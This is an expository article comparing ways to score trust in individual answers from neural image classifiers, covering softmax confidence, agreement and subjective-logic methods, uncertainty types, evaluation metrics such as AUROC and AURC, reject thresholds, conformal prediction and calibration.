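# Scoring trust in a single answer from a neural classifier: uncertainty, agreement and subjective logic compared

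## What it means to score trust in a single answer

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A neural classifier does this with a neural network, a chain of simple numerical operations whose settings are learned from labelled examples. A trust score is a number, or a small set of numbers, that measures how far someone can rely on a single answer from a classifier. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, suggest showing such scores to the people who use a prediction, for instance in medical diagnosis, or using them to pass doubtful cases to a human operator. Researchers have built trust scores in several different ways, and the scores often do not measure the same thing.

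### From pixels to a label

A network that reads handwritten digits is a convenient example. MNIST, the standard dataset for this task, has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with a label from 0 to 9. Half the digits come from US Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students.

*PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) uses a small network that takes in 784 numbers, one per pixel, and passes them to a hidden layer of 128 units. Each unit multiplies every pixel by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant, and replaces a negative total with zero. The resulting 128 numbers are the penultimate features, the network's last internal description of the image. The final layer computes ten weighted sums of these features, one for each digit. These raw class scores are the logits.

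A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one. If *z*ₖ is the logit for digit *k*, its softmax output is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all ten digits. Suppose an image produces a logit of 5 for "7", 3 for "1", 2 for "9" and 0 for everything else. Softmax gives 0.81 to "7", 0.11 to "1", 0.04 to "9" and about 0.005 to each of the rest. The network's answer is the digit with the largest output, here "7".

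That largest output, 0.81, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the simplest trust score and the usual baseline for the others. The softmax formula doesn't guarantee that an answer with an MSP of 0.81 has an 81% chance of being right. The ten outputs sum to one for any input, even a picture of a boot, which belongs to none of the ten classes.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Suppose the network labels 98% of 10,000 test images correctly, making 200 errors. That 98% is a fair estimate of the chance that it will correctly label a digit drawn at random from the same writers. It is a much worse estimate for a particular "7", because the network is more likely to mislabel some images than others.

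In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) trained a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, to an error of 2.07% on single MNIST digits. She then ran it on 10,000 five-digit ZIP codes assembled from real handwriting. It misread 7.0% of them, but the rate varied from 1% for codes starting with 01 (Massachusetts) to 13% for codes starting with 00 (Puerto Rico). Each region had only about a hundred codes on average, so chance probably accounts for a good part of that spread.

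Firmer evidence comes from an older paper, *Cross Validation Comparison of NIST OCR Databases* (Grother, 1993), which compared digits from the two populations later used in MNIST, with 500 writers from each. A classifier that used Census employees' digits as its examples misread 1.7% of other Census employees' digits and 6.8% of the students', a gap far too large to be chance. One difference Grother mentions is that the European 7, with a bar through its stem, was far more common among the students. Accuracy measured on the employees would be a poor guide to how far to trust a reading of a crossed 7.

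### Three families of score

Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020), in *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, used the phrase "answer-level trust quantification" for methods that rate an individual answer, and divided them into three families:

- Uncertainty estimates look at a distribution over possible predictions for the image and treat a wide spread as a reason for doubt.
- Agreement methods check the network's answer against a second, reference classifier.
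- Subjective-logic methods express trust as an opinion, made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and work out an opinion about the answer from opinions about the data and the network.

The agreement family began with Jiang and colleagues. They measure the distance from the image to the nearest training examples of any class other than the predicted one, and divide it by the distance to the nearest examples of the predicted class. A high ratio means the image lies close to the class the network chose. They called the result "the trust score". *Nearest-neighbour trust score* is a less ambiguous name, since every method here produces a trust score. The example for subjective logic was DeepTrust, the framework that Cheng, Nazarian and Bogdan (2020) set out in *There Is Hope After All*.

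The division was made in a single sentence of an introduction, which cited only one paper each for two of the three families. It sorts methods by how they calculate trust, but the families overlap even by that criterion. Evidential networks, for instance, output a distribution over predictions and express it as a subjective-logic opinion, so they belong to two families.

### Four questions a score may answer

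Sorting scores by what they measure is more useful to anyone who has to act on one. There are at least four candidates.

Most users want to know whether the answer is correct. In practice, "correct" means that the answer matches the recorded label, which can itself be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that, on average across ten datasets, at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong.

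**Would the best possible classifier give the same answer?** The Bayes-optimal classifier picks the class that is most probable given the input. It has the lowest possible error rate but still makes mistakes on ambiguous images. Jiang and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how the classes are distributed, that a high nearest-neighbour trust score makes agreement with the Bayes-optimal classifier likely and a low one makes disagreement likely. They add that the score can predict when a classifier is "making an unreasonable decision", but is not guaranteed to predict misclassification.

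The distinction hardly matters on MNIST. The best classifiers reach 99.87% accuracy on the test set, so the Bayes-optimal error should be roughly 0.13% or lower, and a network with 2% error makes nearly all its mistakes on digits that a better classifier would get right. The distinction can matter much more when the classes themselves overlap.

**Does the input resemble the training data?** An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is of a kind the training data did not contain. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that being unsure which label to assign is not the same as having an input of a new kind. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has the features that separate the two. Measuring distances between features from the network's penultimate layer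 does not necessarily help. When they tested a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, a standard distance score separated images of dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The network had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped.

Ouattara and colleagues define trust in an output as evidence that the prediction rests on reliable inputs and parameters (the weights and constants that the network learned). They say that this is neither a probability of correctness nor an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, although it can correlate with both. Cheng and colleagues similarly report that trust, as they define it, does not necessarily go along with accuracy.

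Here are four images, all of which the network labels "7":

| Image | Correct? | Bayes-optimal classifier agrees? | Resembles training data? | Reliable data and parameters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stroke that usually means 7, from a writer who meant 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A perfectly clear 1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A crossed 7, when the training digits had none | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
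| A plain 7, after someone swapped the labels on some training 7s | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would accept both wrong answers in this table and reject the crossed 7, which the network classified correctly. A perfect predictor of correctness would accept the plain 7 without revealing the tampering. If the network had answered "1" for the ambiguous stroke, it would have been correct by luck, and the Bayes-optimal classifier would have given a different answer.

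Ouattara and colleagues tested a real case like the one in the last row. They altered a third of the MNIST training images by adding a visible patch in one corner and swapping the labels of the 6s and 9s among them. With a patch of 4 by 4 pixels, their method gave a trust value of 0.90 for the label 3, which they had not tampered with, and 0.58 for the label 6. In this experiment they specified which pixels and labels the method should treat as untrustworthy, so the result is evidence that distrust in the data carries through to the relevant answers, but not that the method can find tampering by itself.

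### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Work on uncertainty estimates usually distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) defines epistemic uncertainty as high for an input unlike any seen before, and lower once that input joins the training set. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as high where the same input could carry several labels, and more data does not lower it. Aleatoric uncertainty only makes sense for inputs of the kind the training data contains. For example, there is no right way to divide probability between "7" and "1" for a boot.

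To separate the two kinds, they added deliberately ambiguous digits to MNIST and used pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. They measured softmax entropy, which is high when the outputs are spread evenly over the classes. The entropy was high for the ambiguous digits, but for clothing it ranged from low to high and differed between networks trained on the same data. High softmax entropy is therefore a reasonable sign that an input is ambiguous, but it doesn't reliably show whether the input is unfamiliar.

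One image can have both kinds of uncertainty, in different amounts for different classes. *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) shows an MNIST digit that might be a 7, a 4 or a 9. The model's estimate of the ambiguity is reliable for 7 but less so for 4 and 9. For a similar digit, the paper recommends collecting more examples of the doubtful classes.

The split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is less clean than the definitions suggest, partly because it depends on what information the model has. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict a toss better than chance, even though the toss seems purely random. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that, in practice, measuring additional features can reduce the supposedly irreducible kind. Wagstaff gives the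 example of a ZIP code whose last digit, seen on its own, could be a 5 or a 9. The same writer's clear 9 earlier in the code makes this one less likely to be a 9, and the label is indeed 5.

Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. Suppose only two candidate models still fit the data, and one gives all its probability to "7" and the other to "1". *Position* (2025) observes that epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum here if it is defined as disagreement between models, but close to zero if it is defined as the number of models that remain plausible.

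*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (June 2026) undermines the most common description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. It constructs a case with as much uncertainty as a fair coin toss, all of it epistemic by the standard formula. No amount of data from the ordinary source reduces this uncertainty, but a single observation of another type removes it completely. A comparable digit problem would be a symbol that one post office uses for either 1 or 7 and that never appears in the ordinary training images. More of those images would not show which digit the symbol represents, but a call to the post office would. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and proposes replacing the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

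The two terms are still useful as rough concepts for the four questions. Aleatoric uncertainty is the reason a correct answer and a Bayes-optimal answer can differ. Epistemic uncertainty is closest to the question of whether the input resembles the training data. Neither term covers whether the training data are reliable. Ouattara and colleagues tested this on breast-tumour records labelled benign or malignant by replacing every training label. The network matched 96–98% of its training labels but got only 3–4% of the test cases right. More data with the same bad labels would only have reinforced what it had learned.

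### One answer or a whole network

Hryniowski and colleagues contrast answer-level trust with network-level trust, which grades a network as a whole. Their own example is NetTrustScore, introduced by Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*. It averages a quantity called question-answer trust, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. On 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, four well-known networks scored as follows:

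| Network | Correct answers | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.776 |

The grades rank the networks in the same order as accuracy does, but grading right and wrong answers separately is more informative. On wrong answers alone, Hryniowski and colleagues found grades of 0.507 for MobileNet-V2 and 0.435 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50, the more accurate network, was also more overconfident when it was wrong.

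A grade like this can help someone choose a network before using it, but it is the same for every image, so it can't help them decide whether to trust a particular "7". Wong and colleagues criticize uncertainty estimates for ignoring whether the prediction is correct, but no score for new images can use that information. Question-answer trust requires the true label, so it can only score answers that can already be checked.

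## How trust scores are tested

To test a trust score, researchers usually run a network on images with known labels, score each answer, and measure how well the scores separate the answers worth keeping from the rest. Researchers differ on which answers are worth keeping, so a score can pass one test and fail another.

### Three different tasks

In misclassification detection, all the images are of the kind the network trained on, and a good score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection adds unfamiliar images, such as clothing for a network trained on digits. A good score ranks the familiar images higher, whether or not the network labelled them correctly. Other tests damage familiar images with noise or blur. The true label stays the same and the network may still predict it, so these tests can measure how well the score separates either damaged images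 from undamaged ones or wrong answers from correct ones.

AUROC can be used for all of these tests, but it measures something different in each. In misclassification detection, it is the chance that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one. In OOD detection, it is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that most work on OOD detection is presented as a way to catch a classifier's errors but tested on whether it catches outliers. In such a test, a score does better if it rejects answers like the one for the crossed 7, which was unfamiliar but correctly labelled.

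The choice of task can change which trust score does better. Jaeger and colleagues compared MSP with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. They tested both on a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using AURC, an average error rate explained below (lower is better). When they added photographs from a different collection, the Mahalanobis distance had an AURC of 0.185, against 0.208 for MSP. MSP did better on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, with 0.010 against 0.016.

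Even OOD detection is really several tasks. In a critique of OOD detection, Li and colleagues looked for the directions in a network's features that best separated ImageNet photographs from one set of unfamiliar images. Using only those directions raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average. But directions that helped with one unfamiliar set could make detection worse on others, and in practice nobody knows beforehand what sort of unfamiliar image will turn up.

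Changes to training can also help with one task and hurt another. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a network on CIFAR-100, one of them with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image onto another. That copy was slightly more accurate and better at recognising MNIST digits as unfamiliar, but its MSP was worse at ranking answers on CIFAR-100. They recommend two scores with separate thresholds, one to screen out unfamiliar images and one to decide whether to accept the label. Adding the OOD score helped when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training images, but made little difference when they were similar.

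### Ranking and calibration

Calibration and ranking are separate properties of a trust score. If a network gets 98% of its test images right and reports a confidence of 0.98 every time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for finding the errors, and its AUROC is 0.5. If another network's scores put every correct answer above every wrong one, dividing all the scores by ten leaves the ranking perfect, but an answer with a score of 0.09 might then be certain to be right.

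Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) treat ranking and calibration as separate tasks in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. They focus on ranking because good methods for calibrating an existing score were already available, such as temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant.

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. It only makes sense for scores meant as probabilities. The nearest-neighbour trust score is a ratio of distances and can take values such as 3, so its calibration can't be measured until someone converts it into a probability. Ranking measures work on any score because they use only the order of the scores.

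### Five answers, worked through

Suppose five answers, sorted from the highest trust score to the lowest, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. They form six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in every pair except the one formed by the third and fourth answers, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

A risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes with coverage when answers are accepted in order of trust score, highest first. Coverage is the share of answers accepted, and risk is the error rate among them.

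| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | 20% | 0 |
| 2 | Right | 40% | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | 60% | 1/3 |
| 4 | Right | 80% | 1/4 |
| 5 | Wrong | 100% | 2/5 |

AURC, the area under this curve, is the average of the five risks, 0.197. No score could bring it to zero, because two of the answers are wrong and the last steps of the curve must include them. The best possible order is right, right, right, wrong, wrong, which gives an AURC of 0.130. The difference, 0.067, is the excess AURC, which Geifman and colleagues introduced to measure how far a score falls short of the best ranking.

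Studies compute the area in different ways. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026), for example, joins the points with straight lines and divides by the width of the range they cover, which gives 0.196 for the five answers here. According to the same paper, pooling answers from several training runs can also give a quite different AURC from averaging the runs. It is safest to compare AURC values only within one study.

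### Accuracy and the area under the curve

If a trust score is no better than random, the expected risk is the same at every coverage, so the expected AURC equals the network's error rate. A network with 2% error and a useless trust score would have an AURC of about 0.02. That is lower, and therefore better, than the 0.048 that a perfect ranking would have given in Geifman and colleagues' CIFAR-100 example, where the network's error rate was about 29%.

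AUROC can mislead when the methods being compared retrain or alter the network, because a method that adds easily spotted errors can raise its AUROC while making the whole system worse. Jaeger and colleagues found a milder case on CIFAR-10. ConfidNet, which trains an extra module to predict whether an answer is right, had a better AUROC than softmax confidence averaged over randomly thinned copies of the network. But the averaging also made the network more accurate and gave a slightly better AURC. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC because someone choosing a complete system cares about preventing errors as well as catching them.

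For comparing the scores themselves, excess AURC removes the part of the area that no ranking could avoid. It doesn't remove the influence of accuracy altogether. Geifman and colleagues approximate the best possible AURC for an error rate *r* as

*r* + (1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*).

By this formula, random scores have an excess AURC of about 0.02 on a network with 2% error and 0.24 on one with 29% error, although they are equally worthless on both. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules from mass spectra, divides the excess by the difference in AURC between a random ranking and the best one. Random scores then get 1 on any network and perfect scores get 0. The scores for the five answers above get 0.067/0.270, or about 0.25.

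Another problem, which normalising does not solve, is that AURC gives much more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) writes AURC as a sum of the errors, weighted by rank, divided by the number of answers *N*. An error in place *k* from the top has the weight 1/*k* + 1/(*k*+1) + … + 1/*N*. With five answers, the weight is 2.28 in first place and 0.20 in last place. With 10,000 answers, an error in first place counts about 14 times as much as one halfway down.

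Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this emphasis excessive and propose a different area, AUGRC. (The group overlaps with the one that had recommended AURC two years earlier.) They divide the number of accepted errors by the number of all answers, including the rejected ones. AUGRC is thus the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, averaged over every possible coverage. For a network with accuracy *a*, it equals

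AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · *a*(1 − *a*) + ½(1 − *a*)².

For the five answers, this is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12. A plain average over the five steps would give 0.16, but the gap shrinks as the test set grows.

Two other orders of the same five answers show the practical difference most clearly. The first is wrong, right, right, right, wrong, and the second is right, wrong, right, wrong, right. Both have an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUGRC of 0.20, but the first has an AURC of 0.497 and the second 0.347. The first is higher because it has an error at the top.

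Traub and colleagues found a case on CIFAR-10 in which one method had higher accuracy and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446 errors in total, caused the worse AURC. Many of those images were ambiguous or mislabeled, so AURC partly penalized the method for errors in the labels. In a comparison of 13 scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the datasets.

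A steep penalty can still be justified, because a confident error is the most likely to get past every threshold, and some users may want it to count heavily. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, use excess AURC as their main measure and AUGRC as a check. They describe excess AURC as comparable between networks of different accuracy, but the example of the random scores contradicts this. Excess AURC is a fair measure when all the scores rank the same network's answers.

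### From a score to a decision

Using a trust score requires choosing a threshold and deciding what to do with answers that score below it. Often the system accepts answers that score above the threshold, and a person reviews the rest. C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) gives the classic rule for setting the threshold.

Suppose an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none, and handing the image to a person carries a penalty of *d*. If the network's answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average penalty for accepting it is 1 − *p*. Handing the image over therefore has a lower average penalty whenever *p* is below 1 − *d*. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) give the example of *d* = 0.2, where the threshold is 0.8. They also point out that the rule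 only requires knowing which side of the threshold *p* is on.

The "7" with an MSP of 0.81 would just pass. But Chow's rule applies to the true probability. If the network is overconfident and the answer's real chance of being right is 0.7, accepting it gives an average loss of 0.3, compared with 0.2 for passing it to a person. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's single threshold is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results with these thresholds on remote-sensing images.

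The cost *d* can also be hard to state, since it may require deciding, for example, how many minutes of a doctor's time equal one missed tumour. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, compare Chow's approach with two that don't need *d*. One fixes the highest acceptable error rate and accepts as many answers as possible. The other fixes the share of answers to accept and minimises the error rate. They prove that all three lead to the same kind of rule, which accepts an answer when its probability of error is below some cutoff (with a random choice, if necessary, for answers exactly at the cutoff).

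Calibration matters less when labelled data are used to set the cutoff, because any score that ranks answers correctly can then implement the best rule. Chow's formula needs calibrated probabilities only because it sets the cutoff without labelled data.

### Guarantees from held-out data

If someone tries many cutoffs on a few hundred labelled images, one may look good by luck. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, shows how to allow for this, using a CIFAR-10 network with a 7.1% error rate and a target of at most 5% error among accepted answers.

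He set aside 1,000 labelled images that were not used to train the network or build the scores. For each threshold, he counted the accepted answers and the errors among them, then calculated an upper bound on the true error rate. The bound is the highest rate at which so few errors would still be plausible. Because he was testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, he split a total 5% chance of failure equally among them. He then chose the threshold that accepted the most images while keeping the bound at or below 5%.

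With softmax entropy as the score, this threshold accepted 84.8% of the 10,000 test images, and 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong. The observed error is well below 5% because the bound is deliberately cautious. This caution makes thresholds harder to certify when there are few held-out images. With only 250, a threshold would have to accept at least 171 of them to certify a 5% error rate, even if none of the accepted answers were wrong. At that size, no threshold could be certified for a simple feature distance, which ranked errors less well than entropy did. The arithmetic of the bound holds for any network, but these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between scores mean little.

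Conformal prediction offers a related guarantee by returning a set of labels instead of one. Suppose the aim is to include the true label 90% of the time, and 999 labelled images are available. A simple version records the network's softmax output for each image's true label and takes the 900th largest of these outputs as the cutoff. For a new image, the set contains every label whose output reaches the cutoff. If the cutoff were 0.10, the image with outputs of 0.81 for "7", 0.11 for "1" and 0.04 for "9" would get the set {7, 1}. The system could then pass the image to a person because the set has more than one label.

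Both guarantees are averages and don't apply to any particular image. Gogulapati's bound limits the error rate across all accepted answers. Conformal prediction's 90% guarantee is an average over all images, so the sets that contain a single label may be wrong more than 10% of the time.

The guarantees also assume that new images come from the same population as the held-out ones. In Grother's comparison of handwriting, the guarantee for a threshold certified on the Census employees' digits would not have applied to the students' digits, and the calculation would not have revealed the problem.

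### Grading answers after the fact

The measures so far judge a trust score by how it orders or separates answers. Question-answer trust, which Wong and colleagues average into NetTrustScore, instead grades each answer once the true label is known. If the network gives its answer a confidence *C*, such as the MSP, the grade is

*Q* = *C*^α if the answer is right, and *Q* = (1 − *C*)^β if it is wrong.

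The exponents α and β adjust the reward and the penalty. Wong and colleagues set both to 1. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 then gets 0.9, and a wrong one gets 0.1. For each true label *z*, they average these grades into *T*(*z*), and NetTrustScore is the average over labels, weighted by how often each label occurs:

NetTrustScore = Σ *P*(*z*) *T*(*z*).

The reported score for ResNet-50, 0.776, is consistent with the network's accuracy and confidence. The network was right on 75.6% of the 2,500 ImageNet photographs, with an average confidence of 0.887 on right answers and 0.565 on wrong ones. Its score should therefore be 0.756 × 0.887 + 0.244 × (1 − 0.565), or about 0.777. Rounding explains the difference.

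More detailed averages can show where a network has trouble. All four networks that Wong and colleagues tested had low grades for "screen" and "monitor", two labels that can describe the same object. Hryniowski and colleagues broke the grades down into a trust matrix, with one cell for each pairing of the network's answer and the true label. It showed that ResNet-50 confused street signs and switches with high confidence. On photographs of monitors, the network had low confidence when it was right and very high confidence in some of its wrong answers. Developers can use such patterns to decide where to collect more data, but not whether to trust the network's next answer.

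The grade also has an odd incentive built in. Suppose an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the network states a confidence *c*. With both exponents at 1, the expected grade is

*pc* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) = (1 − *p*) + *c*(2*p* − 1).

When *p* is above one half, this expected grade rises steadily with *c*, so the best strategy is to claim complete certainty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, an honest confidence of 0.7 gets an expected grade of 0.58, while a confidence of 1 gets 0.70. Wong and colleagues suggest raising β in medical uses to punish overconfidence more. That lowers the grades of confident wrong answers, but full confidence still has the highest expected grade if *p* is above one half and neither exponent is below 1.

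The Brier score, a much older measure, avoids this. In its simplest form, it is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Its expected value is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*),

which is lowest when *c* equals *p*. As Traub and colleagues note, it mixes calibration with ranking, so it can't replace AUROC or AUGRC for judging a ranking alone. It does at least reward honesty. Imagine that ResNet-50 had stated a confidence of 0.756 for every photograph, matching its accuracy. Its NetTrustScore would have been 0.631, and claiming certainty every time would have raised it to 0.756. The Brier score would have gone from 0.184 to 0.244, a change for the worse.

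## Confidence read from one forward pass

The trust scores that take the least computation for a new image use only the logits from a single forward pass, meaning one run of the image through the network. They add almost no computation to that pass and need no second model or training data.

### Seven scores from the same logits

Take the earlier image again, with logits of 5 for "7", 3 for "1", 2 for "9" and 0 for the other seven digits.

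| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | largest softmax output | 0.811 |
| Softmax margin | largest softmax output minus the second largest | 0.702 |
| Logit margin | largest logit minus the second largest | 2 |
| Maximum logit | largest logit | 5 |
| Entropy | −Σ *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ | 0.741 |
| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ *p*ₖ² | 0.328 |
| Energy | −ln Σ exp(*z*ₖ) | −5.209 |

High entropy, Gini impurity or energy is a reason for doubt, so researchers negate these measures for use as trust scores. With ten digit classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to 2.303, when all ten have the same probability. Gini impurity is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the softmax outputs would differ.

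DOCTOR, an error detector from 2021, has two versions. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) points out that when DOCTOR uses only the softmax outputs, one version is equivalent to Gini impurity and the other to MSP. *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller form that also adjusts the logits and can slightly alter the image, which takes more than one forward pass.

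These scores can rank the same answers differently. Suppose one image gets 0.51 for "7" and 0.49 for "1", while another gets 0.51 for "7" and about 0.054 for each of the other nine digits. Their MSPs are equal. The softmax margin ranks the second image as more confident (0.46 against 0.02), but entropy ranks the first as more confident (0.69 against 1.77). If the softmax outputs were the true probabilities, both answers would have a 51% chance of being right and, by Chow's rule, MSP would be the best possible score. The other scores can outperform MSP only because the softmax outputs are not the true probabilities.

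Energy and the maximum logit also depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the softmax outputs unchanged but raises the maximum logit from 5 to 15 and lowers the energy from −5.2 to −15.2. This level may help show whether an image is familiar, and researchers proposed energy for OOD detection, but it can make misclassifications harder to detect. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested the scores on four pretrained networks and four datasets. The average AUROC for misclassification detection was 0.876 for MSP, 0.874 for the logit margin, 0.870 for entropy, 0.804 for the maximum logit and 0.784 for energy. They had trained only a new final layer for each dataset, and they attribute energy's poor result to the uncalibrated scale of the logits from those layers.

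### The 2016 baseline

Cattelan and Silva trace the use of the logit margin for rejecting answers back to a 1990 paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues. MSP became the standard baseline after Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested it on images, text and speech. Their results for misclassification detection on images were:

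| Dataset | Error rate | AUROC of MSP | Average MSP of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.69% | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.96% | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 0.66 |

MSP ranked the answers well, but its values were a poor guide to the chance of being right. The misread digits had an average MSP of 0.86. The same was true of unfamiliar inputs. The digit network gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91, but the AUROC for telling noise from digits was still 0.90 because most real digits scored even higher.

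Hendrycks and Gimpel blame the exponential in softmax, which turns small changes in the logits into large changes in the outputs. In the example above, raising the logit for "7" from 5 to 6 increases the MSP from 0.81 to 0.92. The baseline also performed poorly in some cases. For a network trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, MSP barely separated newspaper words from weblog words (AUROC 0.61), and average confidence on the weblogs was 0.93.

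### Miscalibration and temperature scaling

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) showed that larger and more accurate networks could have worse calibration. On CIFAR-100, the expected calibration error was 4.9% for a five-layer network from the 1990s and 16.5% for a 110-layer ResNet, whose average confidence was well above its accuracy. Calibration was worse with greater depth, greater width, batch normalisation (a technique that rescales activations during training) and a weaker penalty on large weights.

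Their explanation starts from the training objective, cross-entropy, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the softmax output for the true label. Once a network labels nearly every training image correctly, it can still reduce its cross-entropy by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the cross-entropy on those images got worse, so the network's probabilities were getting worse even as its labels improved. Memorising the training data can't be the only cause, though. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites an analysis showing that logistic regression, a far simpler classifier, is overconfident even with plenty of data and few parameters.

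Temperature scaling corrects the confidence after training by dividing every logit by the same positive number *T*:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

A temperature above 1 spreads the probability more evenly across the classes. With *T* = 1.5, the probability of "7" in the example drops from 0.81 to 0.61. Guo and colleagues chose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out labelled images. This cut the ResNet's calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method, which replaces *T* with a full matrix of weights, overfitted the held-out images and raised the error to 25.5%.

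In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of the logits that never changes the predicted class. They also warn that if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out images, the cross-entropy keeps falling as *T* approaches zero, and every confidence goes to 1. This can happen by chance when the held-out set is small. Forbidding temperatures below 1 prevents it, but also makes it impossible to correct an underconfident network.

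Reported calibration errors may be somewhat too low. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that the binned measure tends to underestimate miscalibration. Overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin can cancel each other out.

### Newer networks can be underconfident

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image networks with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer ones were underconfident. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's error to 0.016 and the older transformer's to 0.021.

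Temperature scaling worsened calibration for some networks on damaged photographs. Blur, noise and similar corruptions lower accuracy more than confidence, so an underconfident network becomes better calibrated without any adjustment. A temperature fitted on clean photographs raises that network's confidence, which makes it overconfident on corrupted ones. For EVA on the most severe corruptions, the calibration error was 0.034 higher with temperature scaling than without it.

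The underconfidence may come from how these networks were trained, but Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause. When they retrained networks on four kinds of medical image, the less accurate networks again generally had larger calibration errors, and both old and new convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers.

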